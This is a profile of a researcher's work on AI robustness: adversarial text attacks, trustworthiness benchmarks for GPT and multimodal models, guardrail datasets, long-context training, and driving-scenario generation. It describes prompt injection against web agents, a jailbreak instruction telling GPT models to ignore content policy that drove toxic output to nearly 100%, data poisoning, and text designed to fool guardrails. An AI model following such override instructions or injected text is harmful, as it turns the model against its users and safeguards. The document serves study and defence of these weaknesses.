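# Chejian Xu: doctoral research on AI robustness and safety at the University of Illinois

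## Education, laboratory and collaborators

Chejian Xu is a computer science researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Xu works with the Secure Learning Lab, computer scientist Bo Li's research group, to find failures in AI systems and measure how often they occur. Since 2021 Xu has published on language models, software for self-driving cars, and AI agents that use websites and other programs. Two further papers, both written with researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, are instead about making language models more capable.

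A few terms recur throughout this work. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. Misspelling "foolish" as "fo01ish" can be enough. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) show that adding a random web address to a question about the population of the Dutch Republic changed three models' predictions about whether a given sentence answered the question. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare models.

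*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its failures before real attackers do. Its usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that produce the result the attacker wanted. This rate means little unless the reader knows what the attacker could see. An attacker with *black-box access* sees a system's outputs but not its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its internal calculations, roughly like an outsider attacking a commercial product.

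A *web agent* is a language model that reads web pages and acts on them for a user. Some web agents use vision-language models, which also take in images. Because strangers write much of what the agent reads, it is vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in that material are meant to divert it from the user's request. An example is an instruction to forward the user's files, hidden in an email.

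### From Zhejiang to Illinois

In 2021 Xu was at Zhejiang University in China, the affiliation given on Adversarial GLUE. The paper lists Xu and Boxin Wang, then at Illinois, as equal contributors. Li was the last author, so Xu was already working with Li's group before moving to Illinois. Five of the other authors worked at Microsoft.

Xu had an Illinois address by April 2025, as listed on *From 128K to 4M*, by Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025), one of the two NVIDIA papers. Xu was still at Illinois in May 2026, when *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), listed Xu as one of eleven core contributors to a system for red-teaming AI agents. These affiliation lines do not give Xu's degree or year of enrolment.

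### The Secure Learning Lab and Bo Li

The lab's long-term aim is to make machine learning systems robust, private and able to generalize, with guarantees that hold in real applications. Its members work on attack and defence together. Some of their attacks change the input to a trained model, while poisoning attacks corrupt the training data. Their defences draw on game theory, logical reasoning over stored knowledge, and *certified robustness*, a mathematical guarantee that a model's result stays within stated limits for every input change of a stated size.

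Xu has worked on both attack and defense, though more on attack and measurement. The defensive papers include COPA (2022), on certifying decision-making policies against poisoned training data, and COMMIT (2024), on certifying systems that combine several sensors. The UIUC Secure Learning Lab's member list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, includes Xu and three of Xu's most frequent co-authors, Boxin Wang, Mintong Kang and Jiawei Zhang. The lab also publishes much of its code on its GitHub page, *AI Secure*, which holds 58 repositories.

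Li has three affiliations, which Chen and colleagues list in the order Virtue AI (a company), the University of Chicago, and Illinois. Li is an associate professor at Chicago. According to *Faculty Profile* (2026), a third-party page from June of that year, Li is also Abbasi Associate Professor at Illinois and a co-founder of Virtue AI, an AI safety startup. The Siebel School's *Bo Li* page at Illinois still lists Li as an assistant professor, but it looks out of date. The same page lists Li's honours, including a National Science Foundation CAREER Award in 2020 and the IJCAI Computers and Thought Award in 2022.

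Xu and colleagues acknowledge funding for Xu and Li from Virtue AI, the National Science Foundation, the defence research agency DARPA, NASA, the AI Safety Fund and others. Xu's Hugging Face profile also shows an update to PolyGuard, a dataset in Virtue AI's account. None of this shows that Xu has worked for the company. Six of the seventeen people who wrote the May 2026 agent paper have a Virtue AI affiliation, but Xu does not. The funding is relevant to the group's attack results because a company that sells AI safety stands to gain from evidence that AI systems are unsafe. Xu and colleagues disclose the tie in both papers.

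### Who worked with Xu on what

Xu's page on the dblp bibliography, last updated in December 2025, lists 19 distinct works, counting a preprint and its published version as one. Li co-authored 17 of them. The other two are a 2022 paper on generating fake motion video and ChatQA 2, the earlier of the two NVIDIA papers.

Boxin Wang is Xu's longest-standing regular collaborator. After Adversarial GLUE, the two co-wrote SemAttack (2022), on attacks that alter text. DecodingTrust (2023), whose 19 authors include Wang and Xu, is a benchmark for the *trustworthiness* of OpenAI's GPT models. In these papers, trustworthiness means a group of separately measured properties such as safety, robustness, privacy and fairness. Wang had moved to NVIDIA by 2025 and is a co-author of *From 128K to 4M*.

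Xu did the driving research with Ding Zhao's group. Zhao and Xu co-wrote four papers: a survey of methods for generating dangerous traffic scenarios, the test platform SafeBench, the scenario generator DiffScene, and COPA. Wenhao Ding, another frequent collaborator on the driving research, led the survey and was second author on SafeBench, after Xu.

Mintong Kang and Jiawei Zhang each co-wrote six of the 19 works, four of them together: MMDT, which extends the trustworthiness tests to models that handle images; two attacks on web agents; and GuardSet-X, a dataset for *guardrail models*, which screen another model's inputs or outputs for unsafe content. Kang also worked with Xu on DecodingTrust and on AdvWave, an attack on models that process speech and other audio. Zhang led ChatScene, which uses language models in the driving work, and KnowHalu, which detects false statements in a model's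 output.

Both web-agent attacks were joint projects with Huan Sun's group at Ohio State University, and the two groups appear to have taken turns leading, judging by the author lists. Zeyi Liao and Lingbo Mo are listed first on EIA, with Xu third. Xu and Kang are listed first on AdvWeb, which was renamed AdvAgent for publication, with Liao and Mo in the middle.

Xu is first author of five of the 19 works: SafeBench, DiffScene, MMDT, AdvWeb and *From 128K to 4M*. They cover driving safety, the trustworthiness of multimodal models, web agents and long-context training. Other people are listed first on the two certification papers, COPA and COMMIT, and Boxin Wang is listed first on Adversarial GLUE and SemAttack. Author order is weak evidence of who did which part, especially on MMDT, which has 25 authors.

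### Long-context models at NVIDIA

Both of Xu's NVIDIA papers are about widening a language model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Engineers count this limit in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The first, *ChatQA 2* (Peng Xu, Ping and colleagues, 2024), extended the context window of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. Chejian Xu, who is not the same person as Peng Xu, was fourth of seven authors, all affiliated with NVIDIA. On four tasks with inputs beyond 100,000 tokens, the new model averaged 41.04, against 33.16 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, but on tasks of up to 32,000 tokens it scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo, 48.15 to 51.93. The team also found that searching a long text and giving the model only the relevant chunks worked better than giving it the whole text, as long as the model received enough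 chunks.

Chejian Xu led the second paper, *From 128K to 4M*, during an internship at NVIDIA, according to its first footnote. Xu's coauthors were Li and six NVIDIA employees. The team started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters and a 128,000-token context window that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. They used it to make three models, called UltraLong-8B, with context windows of 1, 2 and 4 million tokens.

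The first stage of the recipe is continued pretraining, which trains the model further on next-token prediction. Xu and colleagues built a corpus of 1 billion tokens with fewer documents under 4,000 tokens and more over 8,000 than in the source material. They then joined documents end to end until each sequence filled the target window.

The choice of marker between joined texts turned out to matter. Llama has reserved tokens for the beginning and end of a text, but the team used a different marker and let the model attend across the joins. The idea came from ChatQA 2, where Peng Xu and colleagues guessed that training with the reserved tokens leads Llama 3 to ignore whatever came before them, which is a problem when a model must use the whole of a long input.

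The other change concerns position. Llama models record where a token stands by rotating pairs of numbers inside the attention calculation, through an angle that grows with the token's position. Some pairs turn quickly and some slowly. Far beyond the lengths seen in training, the slow pairs reach angles that the model has never met. The team's remedy is based on a method called YaRN, which slows the slow pairs down and leaves the fast ones alone. If a pair has frequency θ and makes r full turns over the original window, its new frequency is

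θ′ = (1 − γ)·θ/s + γ·θ

where γ is 0 when r is below α, 1 when r is above β, and (r − α)/(β − α) in between. The team set α = 1 and β = 4. The scale factor s, which is 8 in the original Llama 3.1, became 128, 256 and 512 for the three models. Going from 128,000 tokens to 1 million therefore makes the window about eight times longer but s sixteen times larger. The extra margin is deliberate, because the team had seen Llama 3.1 get worse as inputs approached its limit.

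This stage took about 5, 6 and 13 hours for the three models on 256 NVIDIA H100 processors. The second stage, instruction tuning, took half an hour per model. It used 100,000 questions with good answers, covering general topics, mathematics and code, to keep the models good at ordinary short tasks. Every example was under 8,000 tokens, so the models' ability to handle long inputs has to come from the first stage.

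The team compared its model with the original model and two other long-context versions of Llama, Gradient and ProLong. RULER is a set of synthetic tests of adjustable length, LV-Eval tests question answering, and InfiniteBench mixes synthetic and realistic tasks, with inputs averaging about 200,000 tokens. The last column shows the average score on five standard short tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

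| Model (window) | RULER, to 128K | RULER, to 1M | LV-Eval, to 256K | InfiniteBench | Short tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (128K) | 88.3 | 61.3 | 23.32 | 24.66 | 61.45 |
| Gradient (1M) | 82.4 | 77.8 | 13.48 | 28.60 | 37.36 |
| ProLong (512K) | 88.9 | 71.2 | 24.65 | 23.54 | 40.81 |
| UltraLong (1M) | 86.6 | 79.1 | 27.02 | 32.14 | 62.47 |
| UltraLong (2M) | 85.0 | 78.2 | 28.90 | 32.49 | 61.06 |
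| UltraLong (4M) | 84.2 | 78.0 | 28.13 | 30.38 | 60.95 |

The three UltraLong models make large long-context gains over the original model. But all three score slightly below it on RULER up to 128,000 tokens, lengths the original could already handle, and the 4-million-token model falls furthest behind.

The average score on short tests did not fall, largely because of gains in mathematics. The 1-million-token model rose from 47.22 to 55.10 on MATH, a set of competition problems, after tuning on data that included mathematics. It gained about two points on one test of general knowledge and lost between one and two points on each of the other three tests. Some of UltraLong's wide lead over Gradient and ProLong on short tests may come from its starting model rather than its training recipe, since UltraLong started from Llama 3.1 and the other two started from the older Llama 3.

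There is less evidence for the longest context windows than the title suggests. RULER stopped at 1 million tokens and LV-Eval at 256,000. Some InfiniteBench inputs exceed 2 million, but the benchmark has no separate score for them. The remaining evidence is a retrieval test in which the model must find a short passkey, such as a six-digit number, in a mass of meaningless text. All three UltraLong models found it every time, at every length up to their limits. But this is an easy test. In the ChatQA 2 experiments, two Llama 3.1 models passed it and then failed when the hidden item was an ordinary sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park.

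The team also tested its design choices one at a time on the 1-million-token model. The InfiniteBench score fell from 26.25 to 22.75 without the document markers, and from 26.25 to 20.18 with ChatQA 2's older position-scaling method in place of YaRN. Extending the context window in one step instead of two raised the RULER score for inputs of up to 1 million tokens from 77.52 to 80.17. Xu and colleagues write that the one-step method did better on all benchmarks, but in their own figures the two-step version of this model was slightly ahead on InfiniteBench, 26.81 to 26.25.

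NVIDIA's project page for *From 128K to 4M* offers the models for download as Nemotron-UltraLong-8B. The paper appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics venue, that July. In that version's abstract, Xu, Ping and colleagues (2026) describe the second stage simply as a way to maintain short-context ability.

This is capability research. Its authors write in the 2025 version that the work "does not address safety alignment" and that the risks of harmful or misleading output and of privacy violations "remain unmitigated". They leave safety training for these models to future work.

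## Benchmarks for the trustworthiness of language and multimodal models

Xu's benchmark papers test safety, which the long-context papers did not. They began in 2021 with small changes to single sentences, and by 2025 they also covered image generators and the filters that companies put around chatbots.

### Altered sentences

Wang and colleagues built Adversarial GLUE from five tasks in GLUE, an older benchmark of language understanding. In one task, a model judges whether a film review is positive or negative. In another, it judges whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. In the other three, it judges whether one text answers, or follows from, another.

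The team then applied 14 kinds of attack. Five change single words, through typos or near-synonyms. Five change the whole sentence, by rewording it or adding an irrelevant phrase such as "and true is true". The other four use human-written examples, either directly or as templates. Most of the automatic attacks need a target model, so the team used three stand-in models built on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models widely used at the time.

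One review in the benchmark describes a film whose force "seems to bubble up from the vast collective memory of the combatants". The attack changed "bubble" to "bybble", and all three stand-in models changed their classification of the review from positive to negative.

A sentence like this had to pass two automatic filters. It had to fool all three stand-in models, not just the one the attack targeted, and a word attack could change at most 15% of the words. (The "bybble" sentence has one altered word in 18.) Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then labelled each sentence that passed, and the team kept it only if at least four agreed and their label matched the original. The human-written examples and the irrelevant additions skipped these checks because the team already considered them valid.

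According to the abstract, around 90% of the machine-made examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators too. The appendix does not support this. For word attacks, all the filters together removed 90% to 95% of the examples, depending on the task, but the automatic filters removed most of these. Between 41% and 64% of the examples were removed only because they failed to fool all three stand-in models, which is unrelated to whether they were valid. People rejected only 10% to 14% of all the examples generated, though that was 53% to 71% of the ones they saw.

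If an altered sentence no longer means what the original did, a model that reads it correctly is marked wrong, and the benchmark understates how robust the model is. The human check did not catch every such change either. One surviving question asks which strangers have "infected your life the most", where the original had "influenced", and the benchmark still labels it a duplicate of a question about influence.

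Models scored much lower on the finished test set of 4,978 examples than on GLUE. ELECTRA's score fell from 93.16 to 41.69, and the best of the ten systems tested, DeBERTa, fell from 92.67 to 60.86. Training methods designed to make models robust helped only a little. The most successful one raised RoBERTa's score from 50.21 to 53.71.

Wang and colleagues address the objection that a benchmark built from particular models' mistakes could rank a new model first just because its mistakes differ from those of BERT and RoBERTa, even if it makes as many. They argue that the examples expose shared weaknesses, since ELECTRA scored below RoBERTa even though it wasn't used to select them. That is decent evidence that the examples transfer, but it doesn't settle whether the ranking is fair. The scores also can't be used as failure rates for ordinary text, because the team kept only the machine-made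 examples that had caused errors.

The "bybble" typo came from CompAttack, one of the five word attacks. CompAttack is closely related to *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022), to which Boxin Wang and Xu contributed equally. *SemAttack* draws replacement words from three sources: typos, synonyms in the WordNet dictionary, and words that BERT represents in a similar way. BERT's representation of a word depends on its context, so "experienced" has "encountered" as a neighbour when it is a verb and "skilled" when it is an adjective. In one review, replacing "experienced sales rep" with "skilled sales rep" changed BERT's predicted rating from the most negative to the most positive.

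The attacker here can see inside the model. SemAttack adds a small change e* to the lists of numbers that represent the words, and adjusts it to minimise

‖e*‖ + c·g(x′)

where x′ is the altered sentence. The first term keeps the change small, g falls as the model moves towards the wrong answer, and c sets the balance between the two. After each step, the algorithm replaces each word with the permitted alternative closest to its shifted numbers. Most words hardly shift, so they stay as they were.

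On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 70.6% to 2.4% while changing fewer than 5% of the words. People's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.9%. They chose between two ratings while BERT chose between five, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the small fall in human accuracy suggests that the sentences kept their meaning. The attack also worked on another model without access to that model. On a different task, sentences with typos designed to fool BERT also fooled a much larger version of DeBERTa 90.5% of the time.

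### Eight properties of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended testing from the robustness of classifiers to eight properties of chatbots. It won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. Xu is not one of the paper's seven lead authors, but Xu's earlier work supplied much of the material for its test of adversarial robustness, one of the eight properties.

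The team tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, plus several small open models. In the table, every score runs from 0 to 100 and higher is better.

| Property | What a high score means | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Avoids rude or hateful text | 47.00 | 41.00 | 80.00 |
| Stereotype bias | Does not agree with stereotypes | 87.00 | 77.00 | 97.60 |
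| Adversarial robustness | Reads altered sentences correctly | 56.69 | 64.04 | 51.01 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Copes with unusual styles and recent events | 73.58 | 87.55 | 75.65 |
| Adversarial demonstrations | Resists misleading examples in the prompt | 81.28 | 77.94 | 55.54 |
| Privacy | Does not reveal personal data | 70.13 | 66.11 | 97.39 |
| Machine ethics | Recognises immoral acts | 86.38 | 76.60 | 40.58 |
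| Fairness | Predicts similar outcomes for different groups | 77.57 | 63.67 | 100.00 |

To test adversarial robustness, the team first ran the GPT models on the existing Adversarial GLUE benchmark. GPT-4's accuracy was 78.41% and GPT-3.5's was 67.37%, compared with 65.77% for the best system on the public leaderboard. Because those examples targeted BERT-like models, the team created a new set, AdvGLUE++, using five word-level attacks, including SemAttack, against the open chatbots Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. On the examples made against Alpaca, GPT-4's accuracy was 55.64% and GPT-3.5's was 49.23%.

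GPT-4's good score on the older set was therefore partly due to which models the attacks had targeted. Some of the drop may also have come from examples that would confuse people too. The main text describes no human check on AdvGLUE++, and the 2021 experience suggests that many unchecked examples would have this problem.

The paper's main finding is that GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but was easier to manipulate. Toxicity is the clearest case. The team asked each model to continue a piece of text 25 times and counted the prompt as a failure if any continuation was toxic. With harmless prompts and ordinary instructions, GPT-3.5 failed on 1.2% of prompts and GPT-4 on 0.3%. When the instructions told the models to ignore OpenAI's content policy and be rude, the rates rose to 99% and 100%. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is easier to manipulate because it follows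 instructions more precisely, including bad ones.

Both models could also reproduce email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of the bankrupt company's messages. They would reveal a secret if the prompt said it was told "confidentially", but not if it said "in confidence".

The team scored the toxicity of all this text with Perspective API, an automated detector of toxic language, and used no human raters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tool has known flaws and possible demographic biases, but reply that earlier studies found its scores generally in line with human judgement. This defence is fair for a jump from 1% to 99%, but weaker for small gaps between models.

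Both GPT models are now more than three years old, so these results are historical. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of the TrustNLP workshop, describes DecodingTrust and similar frameworks as "valuable snapshots" of a single point in time. The review contrasts them with the workshop's own proceedings, so the comparison is not independent, but the point is sound, and Wang and colleagues made much the same one in 2023. They also saw that developers could train a model on the published prompts so that it passes the test without becoming any safer. They therefore released the toolkit so that others could test newer models, and kept newly generated prompts private.

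### Models that handle images

In *MMDT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach of DecodingTrust, which covered only text, to images. Xu was the first of eight lead authors. The benchmark tests models that generate images from text prompts, such as DALL·E 3, and models that answer questions about images, such as GPT-4o. It covers safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy, adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution robustness. An out-of-distribution test might use a prompt rewritten in Shakespearean English or a photograph repainted in the style of Van Gogh.

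For safety, the team recorded how often harmful requests got past a model's filters and how often the output was actually harmful. These rates can differ a lot, which a benchmark that counts only refusals would miss. DALL·E 3 accepted 94.7% of harmful requests that the team had disguised as innocent ones, for example as fiction, but its output was harmful in only 10.6% of cases.

Averaged over all the attacks, the share of harmful outputs from image generators ranged from 11.7% for Amazon's Nova Canvas to 30.6% for Flux. Among models that answer questions about images, it ranged from 1.4% for GPT-4V to 62.1% for LLaVa. Another AI model classified the outputs as harmful or not, so these figures include its mistakes. Xu has also worked on PromptGuard, which adds a learned prompt to an image generator's input to steer it away from unsafe pictures.

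The other tests rely heavily on selected cases. For hallucination, the team ran three surrogate models and kept the 500 hardest cases in each scenario. For adversarial robustness, it kept altered inputs that had already fooled a surrogate. For out-of-distribution robustness, it kept inputs that the surrogates handled correctly in their original form but got wrong after the change.

Scores were low. The highest average accuracy on the hallucination tests was 46.9% among models that answer questions (Nova Pro) and 39.7% among image generators (Flux). No image generator reached 3% accuracy when asked to place three objects in given positions. On adversarial prompts, the best image generator got 62.42% right.

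Xu and colleagues take the hallucination result as a sign that the problem is widespread, and also as a sign that their data is hard. The second reading is safer. A set of the hardest cases can compare models, with the same caveat as Adversarial GLUE, but it cannot show how often a model invents things in normal use. (KnowHalu, another of Xu's projects, tackles the problem in text by checking a model's answers against outside knowledge.)

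The location test's results are easier to trust because the team didn't choose images for having fooled a model. They collected 1,816 Google street views from nine countries, leaving out landmarks and other obvious clues. GPT-4o named the right country for 98.16% of them, the city for 60.23% and the exact ZIP code for 27.13%. Of the ten models, only GPT-4V ever declined to guess, and it did so less than 2% of the time.

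### Combining the scores

In DecodingTrust, Wang and colleagues report eight scores per model and no overall grade. That was wise, because the table above shows that the models' ranking depends on which scores are averaged. The average of all eight puts Llama 2, by far the smallest of the three models, first with 74.7, ahead of GPT-3.5 with 72.5 and GPT-4 with 69.2. Without fairness, GPT-3.5 leads Llama 2 by 71.7 to 71.1.

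Llama 2 scored a perfect 100 for fairness, but a model can do this without making useful predictions. The team gave models census-style facts about people and asked them to predict who earned a high salary. The score measured the gap between groups, such as men and women, in how often the model predicted a high salary. A model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap, so it scores 100. Four of the six small open models got this score. Wang and colleagues note that a higher fairness score also indicates a lower ability to predict.

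Similarly, Llama-3.2 had the lowest group unfairness in MMDT's table largely because it refused to answer. It scored 0.033 on stereotypes and 0.018 on decisions such as hiring, where zero is ideal. The team caught this because it also scored "overkill fairness", meaning answers that sacrifice historical fact for the sake of diversity. Llama-3.2 scored 0.995 on that measure, where zero is again ideal. GPT-4o had more group unfairness, at 0.142 and 0.248, but scored only 0.152 on overkill fairness.

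Any total score would depend mostly on how its designer weighted the separate scores. The separate scores are more useful, as long as the reader also checks how a model got them.

### Guardrail models and written policies

The filters known as guardrail models can also refuse too much. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier tests of these filters relied on each organisation's own list of risks. Their dataset, first called GuardSet-X, is based on published rules instead. Xu is one of six lead authors, and two of the nine authors are affiliated with Virtue AI.

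A software agent collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, including finance, law, education and social media. GPT-4o helped turn them into over 1,000 specific rules, grouped into more than 400 categories of risk. Language models with few safety restrictions then wrote messages that broke each rule. Another prompt produced safe counterparts to the unsafe messages, on the same topic but with the intent reversed, so a filter that reacts only to the topic will misclassify one message in each pair. For example, a rule against insider trading might yield a request for help with a trade based on leaked results and a question about what the law forbids.

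The team also varied the format, from single statements to whole conversations, and added text designed to fool the filter, for example by giving it an unrelated reasoning task. The finished dataset has over 100,000 items.

None of the 19 guardrail models did well in every domain. The main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a filter catches unsafe messages without raising many false alarms. IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) scored 90.4 on finance but 63.8 on code generation. It also beat the larger Granite Guardian model on finance and law.

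Newer versions were not always better either. Meta's LlamaGuard improved from 49.7 in version 2 to 62.1 in version 4 on messaging platforms, but on rules from the GDPR, the European privacy law, it fell from 64.4 to 32.7 in the larger version 3 model and 6.0 in version 4. Kang and colleagues also found that guardrails tended to err by letting unsafe messages through rather than by blocking safe ones, and that most remained vulnerable to the added attack text. Guardrails did better on whole conversations than on single requests, and resisted attacks better when the risk was severe.

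Some of the lowest scores need careful interpretation. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none of the unsafe finance messages, but a general content filter may not have been meant to enforce finance rules. The method is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4o helped write the rules and also runs LLM Guard, one of the 19 guardrails tested. LLM Guard had the best F1 score in all three social media tests, but not in any other field.

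## Safety tests for self-driving software

Dangerous traffic situations are hard to collect for tests, whereas researchers can extend a chatbot benchmark by writing more prompts. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) puts the rate of safety-critical situations at about one per 30,000 miles of driving. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in California's 2020 figures, at least five companies had test cars that drove more than 10,000 miles without a human taking over. Most of those miles were uneventful, so they are weak evidence of how the software would react to a child chasing a ball into the road.

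### Three sources of dangerous scenes

Developers therefore create dangerous scenes in simulation. Ding and colleagues sort the methods by the information that each one uses.

Data-driven methods replay recorded traffic, alter it at random, or train a model to produce more traffic like it. The resulting traffic looks real but is mostly as safe as the original recordings. Adversarial methods search for crashes. For example, a program might control a simulated pedestrian and adjust its movements in response to the self-driving car until the two collide. These methods find failures faster, but the traffic may break road rules or the laws of physics. Knowledge-based methods build in such rules, for example that cars cannot overlap and should face along their lane. But people have to write these rules, and the rules will not cover every danger.

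Ding and colleagues state the shared goal as choosing the settings θ of a scene generator to maximise

E[g(F(x))], with x drawn from p_θ

where x is a scene, F(x) is what the driving software does in it, and g measures the risk. One common risk measure is time to collision, the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. A 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives two seconds.

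A useful test scene must be possible as well as risky. A scene may also work against only one self-driving car, because a simulated vehicle that learns, step by step, to hit that car may miss another that takes a different path. Ding and colleagues also warn that training a car on worst cases can make it too cautious, a problem that also appeared in Xu's later experiments.

### SafeBench

By 2022 researchers had tested many scene generators, but in different simulators, on different software and with different measures. Xu and colleagues built SafeBench to compare them under the same conditions. It runs on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and has ten routes for each of eight types of pre-crash situation identified by the US road safety agency, such as an obstacle on a straight road or an unprotected left turn.

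Two of the four generators are adversarial. One chooses starting positions, and the other alters the paths of surrounding vehicles. The remaining two are knowledge-based. One tries out settings for hand-written rules, and the other optimises paths within physical and traffic constraints.

The team tested four driving programs, SAC, TD3, PPO and DDPG, named after the reinforcement learning methods used to train them. Each had learned by trial and error in ordinary traffic, with rewards for following its route and penalties for collisions and speeding. For the main results, each program received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its forward speed, its turning speed, and a signal indicating whether a vehicle was in front.

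Ten measures cover safety (such as collisions and running red lights), function (such as how much of the route the car completed) and etiquette (such as sharp acceleration). The overall score is a weighted sum of these measures, and higher is better.

| Driving program | Ordinary traffic | Dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 |
| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 |
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 |
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 |

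Part of this fall comes from how the scenes were selected. The team generated 3,140 scenes, ran them on these same four programs, and kept the 2,352 that caused collisions for at least two of them. Selection does not explain all of the fall, because even before this step, between 48.9% and 73.4% of the scenes, depending on the generator, caused a collision for a separate stand-in program. After selection, the range was 77.3% to 81.1%.

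Xu and colleagues also see a trade-off between performance in ordinary traffic and in dangerous traffic, but the evidence for it is weak. PPO was the best program in dangerous scenes and only 0.014 behind the leader in ordinary ones, while DDPG did badly in both.

The separate measures are more informative. PPO had the lowest collision rate, 60.3% compared with 82.9% for SAC, but it ran red lights and stop signs most often. It also got further along its routes, so it may have passed more lights and signs.

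### DiffScene

SafeBench's adversarial generators could cause crashes, but the traffic they produced was sometimes implausible. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) proposed *DiffScene* to fix this, presenting an early version at a workshop. Xu, Petiushko and colleagues published the full paper at the AAAI conference in 2025.

DiffScene uses a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. Such a model learns to turn random noise into a plausible example by removing a little noise at a time. Here the example is a vehicle's path, stored as its state and action at each moment. Left alone, the model produces ordinary driving. DiffScene pushes each denoising step towards danger by drawing the next version of the path τ from a normal distribution with mean

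μ + Σg, where g = ∇J(τ)

Here μ is the path that the model would otherwise aim for, Σ is the spread of the noise, and g is the direction in which the score J rises fastest. J is a weighted sum of three objectives:

- Safety: minus the smallest distance between the two cars, plus a bonus if they collide.
- Functionality: the share of its route that the tested car fails to complete.
- Constraint: minus the total gap between the vehicle's speed and a normal driving speed.

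A second model predicts J from the path and supplies the gradient. After each denoising step, the algorithm resets the start of the path to the vehicle's true starting state.

The team generated 100 scenes for each of three situations and used them to test SAC, PPO and TD3 driving programs. None of the programs crashed in ordinary traffic, but in the generated scenes their average collision rate was 85% at crossings, 87% in red-light scenes and 79% in right turns. The best of six other generators reached 72%, 73% and 68%.

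DiffScene's paths were also the closest to ordinary driving in 14 of 15 comparisons, though "ordinary" here means how programs drive in simulation, which may not be how people drive. The diffusion model learned from 6,995 paths that reinforcement learning programs had driven in CARLA, and the reference paths came from a SAC program too. As the team added optimisation steps to make the scenes more dangerous, both the collision rate and the distance from ordinary paths rose.

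Further training on DiffScene's scenes also cut a SAC program's crash rate in the crossing situation's test scenes from 90% to 26%. Training on the next best generator's scenes cut it to 32%. The team left out results where the car failed to complete more than 70% of its route, since a car that barely moves can avoid most crashes.

### ChatScene

DiffScene still needs an engineer to choose the situation and write the objectives. *ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024) starts from a sentence instead. Language models can easily describe dangerous situations, but when they program one in Scenic, a language for setting up simulated scenes, their code often fails to run or calls functions that do not exist. The team therefore used GPT-4 to help write a library of short Scenic snippets, corrected them by hand, and stored each with several descriptions.

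Take this description: a self-driving car is on a straight road, and the car in front brakes suddenly as it approaches. The language model splits it into three parts:

- Behaviour: the other car suddenly brakes when the self-driving car approaches.
- Geometry: a straight road.
- Starting position: the other car is directly in front.

ChatScene turns each part into a list of numbers representing its meaning and retrieves the snippet whose description is most similar. The behaviour snippet makes the other car follow its lane, then brake when the self-driving car comes within a set distance. The geometry snippet puts the self-driving car in the middle of a lane, well away from any intersection. These two snippets, the position snippet, and some fixed settings for the map and car model form a complete program that CARLA can run.

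The program sets only a range for the other car's speed (0 to 10), the trigger distance (0 to 20) and the braking force (0 to 1). ChatScene runs 50 simulations per description and route. Every ten runs, it narrows each range to within one standard deviation of the average of the values that caused crashes. It then keeps the two crashes with the lowest overall scores.

Zhang and colleagues report that ChatScene raised the collision rate by 15 percentage points over earlier generators, and that training on its scenes lowered the rate by a further 9 points. The collision rate was 83.1% with ChatScene and 67.6% with the best earlier generator, a relative increase of 23%. After training on ChatScene's scenes, a SAC program crashed in 4.3% of test scenes, compared with 13.5% after training on the best competing generator's scenes, a relative reduction of 68%. Before this training, it crashed in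 55.9%.

The training result also shows that most of the crashes in these scenes were avoidable, since one program learned to avoid nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues found that with longer training the car learned to stop, much as the 2022 survey had warned. So they considered only versions that completed more than 30% of the route, and reported the one with the fewest collisions. Choosing the best version this way exaggerates the result. Still, the car's overall score, which includes route completion, rose from 0.632 to 0.905, so it was not avoiding crashes just by stopping.

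### Guarantees instead of tests

Tests can find failures but can't prove that none exist. Certified robustness rules out failures, but only for the changes it covers. Both of Xu's certification papers are relevant to driving.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, deal with poisoned training data. They consider software that learns from logged driving or game play, where an attacker may have tampered with some of the logs. COPA divides the logs into, say, 50 groups, trains a separate policy on each, and lets the policies vote on every action. Adding or removing one log affects only one policy. Suppose 35 policies vote to brake and 15 to keep going. Nine such changes could at worst make the vote 26 to 24, so the car would still brake. (Replacing a log counts as two changes, one removal and one addition.)

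COPA can also guarantee a minimum total reward for a whole run. It finds this minimum by following every course of events that the poisoned votes could cause, assuming a simulator with no randomness. Wu and colleagues tested COPA on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and a simple highway simulation. Counting votes over several recent moments strengthened the guarantees in Freeway, where the right action changes slowly, but often weakened them in Breakout and the highway simulation.

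The method requires training and running 50 policies, each on about a fiftieth of the data. The guarantee does not hold if the attacker changes too many logs or alters the training algorithm.

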